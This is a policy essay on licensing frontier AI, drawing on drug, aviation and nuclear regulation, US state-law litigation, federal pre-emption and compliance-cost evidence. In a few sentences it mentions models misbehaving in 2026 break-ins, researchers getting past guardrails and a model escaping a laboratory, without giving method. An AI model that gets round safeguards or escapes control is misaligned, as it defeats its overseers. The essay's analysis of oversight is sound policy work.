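An AI regulator might face more pressure to approve a model than to block it. The developer could be one of the world's richest companies, with millions of customers asking for the model, while the people who would be harmed in a catastrophe don't know in advance who they are. After a first disaster, the regulator would probably face more pressure to block models.

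### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

American drug licensing grew out of two disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. The company that sold it had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. Congress responded with a law that required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. Thalidomide later injured about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. The United States had only 17 cases, according to *Certified Safe*, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. In 1962 Congress gave the agency more time and required evidence that drugs work.

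The FDA has since made both errors, approving some unsafe drugs and reviewing others too slowly. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the drug may have caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and led to the loss of at most 56,000, through drugs that later proved unsafe.

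Amodei, who wants faster drug approval but more regulation of AI, says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended. But most of that time goes to clinical trials, and testing a model does not require waiting years to see what happens to patients.

*Certified Safe* prefers aircraft certification as a model, and notes that American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in all. The FAA had approved the MAX in 2017 with new software that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

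The FAA had left much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing changed the plane's flight-control software so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the plane did not know. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. A regulator with the legal power to stop a product can therefore still fail if it depends on the company for information.

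Strict licensing can be slow and expensive, as one nuclear reactor design shows. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing a 12,000-page application. It applied at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished certifying the design in January 2023. Later that year, NuScale and its customers cancelled what would have been its first American plant because costs had risen.

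Delays in licensing nuclear reactors can kill people if coal plants supply the electricity instead. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. Licensing is only part of the reason the United States has built so few reactors, since cheap gas and construction overruns also discouraged investors. But a regulator that considers only the dangers of reactors will not count the deaths from coal, and an AI regulator could make the same mistake by ignoring, for example, the software flaws that a blocked model would have helped people fix.

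### No agreed test of safety

Licensing works best when the regulator knows what to test. An FAA rule requires an airliner's emergency lights to stay on for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody can yet write an equally clear rule requiring that a model not deceive its developer. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define and the harm it might do is deeply uncertain. Unlike a pill, a model can change after approval, because its developer can give it new tools or train it further. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) adds that even "dangerous capabilities" has no self-evident meaning that a regulator could apply.

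Existing tests can also miss serious problems. A regulator relying on Anthropic's own checks would not have foreseen the misbehaviour in the 2026 break-ins.

Regulators could require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer might argue that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and support this with tests in which experts tried hard to get such help. If the model could help, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards stop people from getting that help. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

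A regulator can approve models without writing every test in advance, but it must be able to recognise a bad argument. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so had missed the danger. Developers writing a safety case for an AI model would also be tempted to assume it was safe, particularly if a competitor was about to release its own model.

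### Expertise and capture

Few people can find the weak points in a frontier developer's argument, and the government would have to compete with the developers to hire them. The main federal pay scale is capped at a little under $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees partly because it had too few specialists of its own. Stanford HAI recommends incident reports and audits partly because they let the government learn about the risks without drastically increasing its capacity.

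A regulator that depends on an industry for knowledge may come to serve it, which economists call regulatory capture. Established developers might welcome costly rules that keep out new competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring new accusations of this kind. A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so it is more useful to ask which firms the rule burdens. The revenue and spending thresholds Anthropic proposes would exempt most start-ups.

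Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that having no regulator can also let companies decide public policy. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded it had to shut the models down for everyone. The order came after Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way past the models' guardrails and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings. Rasser would create an agency by statute, with its own staff and protections against capture.

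Anthropic suggests that the government rate private evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high, so that evaluators do not favour the developers that hire them. A pollution-control experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides good evidence for this. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors the factories had hired as usual. The factories also reduced their pollution. Checking a developer's claim about a model would be harder, because a second evaluator cannot simply repeat a measurement, as an auditor can with factory emissions.

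### Harm before release

Requiring a licence only for release would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because the models were running in the companies' own tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and other researchers, argued that a licence for release might be inadequate because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because developers already use models internally and test them with outside workers. The paper suggested that a licence for development could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run.

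Permission to train a model would still not cover much of what happens inside the company afterwards. A developer might use dozens of unfinished versions to write code or run experiments, and requiring approval for each could delay routine research every week. The regulator could instead require approval only when the developer gives a model new powers, such as access to the internet or to the code that trains its successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds it more practical to evaluate models before they help build successors than to ban self-improvement, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them.

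Internal use is also easier to hide than a public release. *Certified Safe* lists secret internal deployment among the main difficulties of enforcement and recommends better protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check how a developer uses its computers, but they would pose the same security risk as court-appointed monitors.

### SB 1047 and the European power to withdraw

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024, Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would not have created a licence, because developers would have judged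 the risk themselves and the attorney general could have sued them if they judged it badly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Any licensing scheme that uses a computing-power threshold has this weakness. That is a good reason to revise the threshold regularly, but not to leave the largest models unregulated if they are the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities.

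The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the AI Act. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to recall products is an approval regulator "in all but name", because companies will seek its agreement before any release. That claim seems too strong for the AI Act. A developer may release a model without the Commission's consent, and the Commission has to justify withdrawing it and may have to defend the decision in court. The burden of proof therefore stays mostly with the regulator. Withdrawal also comes too late if the model's weights have been available for anyone to download.

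### Licensing without a statute

The United States acquired some features of licensing in 2026, although the president had denied planning to introduce it. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

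Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The company had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon since March, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was made for safety or political reasons. A licensing statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal could have made the reasons clearer.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models before release but objects to secret rules. She points out that export controls have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October.

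Congress may soon consider a statute. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist a bill. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Licensed private regulators

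Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must hire a private regulator licensed by the government. The government sets safety goals, private regulators compete to find good ways of meeting them, and a regulator that fails loses its licence. Private regulators could pay enough to hire experts. But they might compete by being lenient, and the government would find that hard to detect if the main goal was to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened.

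Some versions reward developers for taking part. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Ball made a similar proposal that year. The protection would attract developers to a voluntary scheme and spare juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care. However, a certified developer would have less reason to adopt a safeguard that its regulator had not thought of, and injured people might receive nothing if the regulator's standard was too low. By contrast, under Anthropic's proposal, complying with federal rules would not give a developer immunity or even a presumption that it had been careful.

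### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject licensing. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), they argued that malicious developers would ignore the rules and that training would soon become too cheap to police. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, could be trained for under $1 million. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44. Licensing could therefore gain a few years at most without increasingly intrusive surveillance.

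They also expected licensing to leave a few companies in control of AI. If thousands of products depended on one licensed model, a single flaw could affect all of them, and its developer would greatly influence what people could say and read. These objections partly conflict, because rules that nobody can enforce do not protect incumbents much. But both could be true if licensing stopped law-abiding small firms and missed criminals.

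In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed making society more resilient instead. Defenders would concentrate on where attacks do damage. For example, email providers can block fraudulent messages regardless of which model wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. These measures are useful even if fears about AI prove exaggerated, and they still work when someone trains a dangerous model illegally or in another country.

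Cost is a stronger objection to relying on licences for long than to licensing the frontier itself, since the leading developers need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* estimates that Chinese developers would match a restricted American model within months, or a year at most. It also warns that if regulators held back several generations of models, society would have to adapt to all the advances at once when the models were released.

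Advocates of licensing reply that some harms leave no opportunity to recover. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the damage afterwards, which is impossible after an existential catastrophe. Resilience has a similar limit, because email fraud filters can improve with daily experience, but a society might have only one chance to contain an engineered pandemic.

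Even a short delay could be valuable if defenders used it well. Software companies can repair many flaws in a few months, particularly if they have early access to the model that finds them. Biological defences take longer to build, and Anthropic notes that disease surveillance and stockpiles take years. A licence that delayed a model by six months would do more against cyberattacks than against pandemics, unless the government had already started building the biological defences.

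## Free speech, federal pre-emption and the limits on state rules

American courts can strike down even a sensible safeguard. The First Amendment restricts federal and state laws that interfere with speech, and it matters more for AI than for most products because a model's output is largely words and images. Federal law can also pre-empt, or displace, state law. Elon Musk's AI company has sued three states over AI laws since December 2025, and the Trump administration has spent the past year trying to stop states from setting their own rules.

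### When a rule about a model is a rule about speech

A law that requires a developer to guard its model's weights, or to disconnect its test computers from the internet, raises little free speech difficulty because it regulates what the company does, even though the model writes text. Requiring the developer to publish a safety framework makes the company speak, so a court will examine that requirement under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests the court might use.

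| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

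Commercial speech includes advertisements and other speech that proposes a sale, but courts disagree about what else it covers. They have also become less willing to call a disclosure uncontroversial since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists disagree about AI's dangers too, so the warnings that Florida wants ChatGPT to display at every login could face the same objection.

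Rules on product design are harder to classify. An age check works the same way whatever the chatbot writes, which helped the judge in Garcia treat it as a feature of a product. Florida's proposed ban on first-person language also looks like a design rule, but OpenAI could comply only by changing what ChatGPT says.

A law that dictates which answers a model may give comes closest to ordinary censorship. The model has no rights, but users have a right to receive information, and a developer may claim a publisher's right to choose what it publishes. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a social network expresses itself when it applies its own rules about which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but asked whether that would still be true if the company left the choice to an AI system. The First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse images or true threats, wherever they come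 from. No court appears to have decided whether a state may bar a model from explaining how to make a pathogen.

Licensing could raise a similar problem. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the government could not make the mathematician Daniel Bernstein get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The panel considered the code speech and the licence a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could use the panel's reasoning, although nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code.

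### The challenge to California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether copyright protects it and whether it contains personal information. xAI, as the company was then called, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Mother Jones, whose publisher supports California in the case, reports in *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* that Anthropic and OpenAI are complying with the law.

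On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because customers can use the information to choose between models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence the output of xAI's models, and cited a complaint about biased data. Bernal answered that the complaint came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself is meant to steer a model's output.

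Bernal might have found the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* mainly against misleading advertising. Under that test, he wrote, xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing". But it had not shown that it was likely to win, which a preliminary injunction requires.

xAI also called the law too vague and, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, claimed that it took trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Even if these arguments succeed on appeal, they threaten other disclosure laws less than the free speech claim does.

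xAI argued in its appeal that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the law covers "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a leading free speech organisation, supports the state, and argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

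The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

### What a ruling could mean for safety laws

The Ninth Circuit's 9 November decision on California's two climate disclosure laws may be a better guide to the future of safety frameworks than AB 2013. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that California probably could not make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of how climate change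 might affect their business. It applied strict scrutiny to those assessments because they required predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

A list of training data resembles the emissions figures that the court allowed, as does a statement that a developer tested a model on a certain date or that an outsider took part. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that California's SB 53 requires are less like those figures, because they are predictions about a subject that has become political. An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, even though those reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence. Sending a risk assessment only to officials therefore may not protect the requirement from a free-speech challenge.

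California still has good arguments for SB 53. The law covers the developer's own product, whereas much of the climate law concerned other companies' emissions or events in the wider world. SB 53 also lets each developer write its own framework, and the Ninth Circuit suggested in a 2024 social media case that a state could require companies to disclose policies they already had. On these precedents, the framework and incident-report requirements look easier to defend than the risk-assessment requirement.

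The climate judges also objected that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies write about them. By the same reasoning, ordering an AI developer to isolate its tests might be legally safer for a legislature than requiring it to explain how it isolates them, which is odd because the order interferes more with the business.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there might follow them. The Supreme Court could also take up the question. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California, thinks the company will probably lose, but that the consequences of a win are serious enough to prepare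 for. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) notes that the climate ruling was 2–1 and that the dissenting judge would have blocked even the requirement that companies report their own emissions.

A federal disclosure law would have to pass the same tests, so replacing the state laws with an act of Congress would not avoid the problem.

### Minnesota and Colorado

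A Minnesota law in force since 1 August 2026 restricts "nudification", the use of AI to turn pictures of real people into sexual images. Penalties run up to $500,000 per violation. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, sued in late July, arguing that the law can apply to consensual images and holds a provider responsible for what users make even if safeguards are in place.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, he noted that the company had waited more than two months after the governor signed the law, and found it had not shown that it was likely to face fines or lose customers soon. It had already disabled nudification for users in Minnesota. The company appealed the same day. The ruling gives little guidance on how much of a model's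 output a state may control, but it shows that a developer that complies early can find it harder to get emergency relief.

Colorado's SB24-205, a 2024 law meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems, was halted without a judge finding it unlawful. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the suit, a move that Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) described as the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation. The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes but exempts some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

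The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI not to enforce the law for the time being. Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that the judge let the department join and suspended the deadlines within hours. A state may have many reasons to pause enforcement, so the agreement is not evidence that the federal argument was right. That argument would also be of little use against a frontier safety law, because a duty to test whether a model can help make a weapon does not depend on anyone's race or sex.

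### What an executive order can do

The Colorado intervention followed an executive order Trump signed in December 2025. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also told Commerce to withhold some of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

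The order cannot itself cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but a president's instructions to officials do so only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The task force therefore has to show that a state law breaks an existing rule. There was no federal AI statute for Colorado to contradict, which may be why the department relied on equal protection there.

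Withholding money pressures states without overriding their laws. But Congress created the broadband programme, so officials can add conditions only within the limits it set. Weiser threatened to sue over the order. Commerce had still not published its list of state laws in the spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The order also directed two agencies to look for ways to override state laws under existing statutes. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law requiring a model to alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. Agency rules can displace state law if Congress has authorised them. Neither agency's statute mentions AI models, so states would have strong grounds for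 a challenge.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle most of this with a statute, but it has repeatedly failed to pass one. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework asking Congress to "preempt state AI laws" the administration considered too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

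In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but not from regulating how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo audits every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

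Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which a different committee has to consider. Trahan's office said the package would displace AB 2013 and move the issues covered by the three frontier safety laws to the federal level.

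According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to pre-empt only state laws less strict than the federal one, and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. States could keep or pass stricter laws, so developers would still face different rules in different states.

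Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. That is enough for the House to pass a bill that leaves strict state laws alone, but the bill would need some Republican support to reach the president, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every seat were filled and every member voted.

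The wording of any pre-emption clause could also affect lawsuits. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have left general consumer protection laws in place, and Florida and the eight states rely on such laws against OpenAI. But a court order to stop training a model affects how a developer builds it, so OpenAI could argue that federal law pre-empted the order. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in 2008, when it ruled that a federal law barring state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from federal ones also barred many injury suits over devices the Food and Drug Administration had approved. A similar clause for AI could block claims for damages as well as state regulation.

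### How much harm a patchwork does

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that "50 different state regulatory regimes" threatened to stifle innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, says that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the states keep passing different laws.

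State laws can impose different duties without conflicting. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's longer deadline. In such cases, the strictest law largely determines the cost of compliance. Costs add up when each state requires separate work. If ten states each required an audit by a different auditor, a developer would have to show its confidential documents to ten firms, which would be expensive and increase the risk of leaks. A true conflict, in which one state requires what another forbids, would be worse, but it is unlikely for now because the three frontier laws are similar.

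A more serious objection is that one state can make policy for the whole country. SpaceXAI could disable a feature only in Minnesota, but a state's rule about training, or a state court's order to halt it, in practice applies everywhere. If Vermont, with about 0.2% of the population, required a year of testing before training, every American might have to wait for the model, though Vermont's legislators answer to very few of them.

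A developer could respond to a Vermont law by leaving the state, and it would lose few customers. It could hardly leave California, which has more than a tenth of the country's people and is home to several of the leading developers. Large states are therefore more likely to set national policy than small ones. The Constitution may allow this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the farmers who had to comply were in other states.

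The benefits of a safeguard also cross state lines. If California's rules prevent an engineered pandemic, people in Vermont benefit without having voted for the rules or paid to enforce them. A state legislature may regulate too little as well as too much. This is a reason for Congress to set the rule, but not a reason to have no rule until Congress acts.

Defenders of state laws also value the chance to try different rules. Illinois is trying compulsory audits and New York a specialised office, and Congress could copy whichever works better. Comparing states can show which reporting deadline is practical or whether auditors find anything, but it is unlikely to show which state best prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare and a model that escapes from a laboratory in California can do damage anywhere.

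The states also do not divide neatly by party. Republican-led Texas forbids developing AI that encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes, and a law professor told AP that the White House's plan could remove parts of Texas's AI code while leaving others. The states' strongest argument is that Congress has not enacted a replacement. A single federal standard as demanding as Obernolte and Trahan's June draft could reasonably replace overlapping state duties, since the draft's fines would accumulate daily and its audits would be twice as frequent as Illinois's. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have removed the state rules without adding any safety duties.

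## What regulation costs in innovation

David Sacks has warned that state rules would stifle innovation. Assessing that warning requires asking how a rule would do so. Complying costs money, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. A rule can also delay a product, leave investors unsure what the law requires, or take skilled people away from research.

Suppose a law's paperwork costs $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up earning $10 million, 0.4% for a company at the state laws' $500 million threshold, and about 0.003% for a developer earning $68 billion, Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The state frontier laws exempt the start-up from most duties, so the usual complaint that regulation crushes small firms is a weak objection to these laws. Small companies could still suffer indirectly if a rule delayed the frontier models they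 build on.

The delay a rule causes depends on its type. California's SB 53 lets a developer publish its documents on the day of release, so it should cause little delay, while a licence or an injunction could hold up a model for months.

Legal uncertainty affects even the richest developers. OpenAI cannot know whether one of nine state courts will order it to stop developing new models. Legislators can also create uncertainty by trying to reduce regulatory burdens. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* criticised the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, for changing core provisions only months before they were due to apply. Companies that had prepared early might have spent less if they had waited.

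Large developers also lose research time to regulation. They can easily afford lawyers, but few people understand their models well enough to answer a regulator's questions, and those people would otherwise be doing research. Some of this diversion is intentional, though, and a researcher who moves from making a model more capable to studying how it might escape a test is still doing research.

### The price of compliance

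The European Commission estimated some of these costs in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. For an average "high-risk" system costing €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up with one product can't spread that cost over dozens of products, as a large company can. These figures exclude the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

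Estimates for the American frontier laws are cruder. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several language models to estimate how much work an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $300 an hour, the highest comes to $840,000, which Anthropic earned in less than seven minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

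Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and these ones leave out the yearly audits that Illinois will require. But even if the true cost were 100 times as high, it would be $84 million, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. The direct cost of compliance is therefore a poor argument against the state laws. Opponents who object to delay or uncertainty would have to show that these laws cause much of either.

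### A threshold in France

Some of the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from French labour law. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. These requirements give the owner of a company with 49 employees a reason not to hire another.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to file patents, but the share of firms filing them dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists also examined how manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products rose. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents, but firms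 with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. A new invention might have made them grow past the regulatory threshold of 50 employees.

Using a model fitted to these results, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The decline appears only in incremental patents, not in radical ones. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to try for an innovation big enough to make crossing worthwhile.

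A revenue threshold of $500 million could similarly affect an AI company, though probably much less. A company that doubles its revenue every year goes from $499 million to $501 million in about two days, and is unlikely to give up that growth to avoid paperwork. A computing threshold is easier to stay below because a developer chooses how much computation to use. A developer that planned to use slightly more than 10²⁶ operations might use slightly less, though one competing at the frontier would soon need far more.

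The 5.7% estimate does not apply to frontier AI either. A works council's minimum budget rises with the payroll, so it discourages growth even in companies already past the threshold, whereas a safety framework costs roughly the same whether a developer earns $1 billion or $50 billion. The finding about radical inventions is mildly reassuring because frontier developers mostly aim for large advances, but French manufacturers with fewer than 100 employees are weak evidence of how those developers would respond.

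### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison for AI. It limits how companies collect and use personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in European and American start-ups before and after that date. It found that the number of weekly deals for European start-ups was 17.6% lower than if it had followed the American trend.

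The same economists extended the data to cover January 2014 to April 2019 and found a 26.1% reduction in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The reduction was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied more on data. A data law should affect these companies most, so the pattern supports the view that GDPR caused at least part of the decline.

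Uncertainty may explain some of the fall in venture investment after GDPR. The law did not state exactly what a company had to do, and large platforms announced their own plans only around the date it took effect. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that distant investors would find such a law harder to assess. They found that American investors led 20.63% fewer monthly deals in the EU, relative to deals in American start-ups. The fall for European investors was 12.98% and not statistically significant. Americans also joined more deals as junior partners of European investors, who presumably understood the local rules better.

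These comparisons can exaggerate the total loss. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month, and GDPR leads investors to move 10 deals from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 deals and America has 110. Europe appears to be 18% below the American trend, although it has lost only 10% of its deals and the combined total is still 200.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied products instead of investment, following 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the losses included apps that would have become popular. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that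 consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

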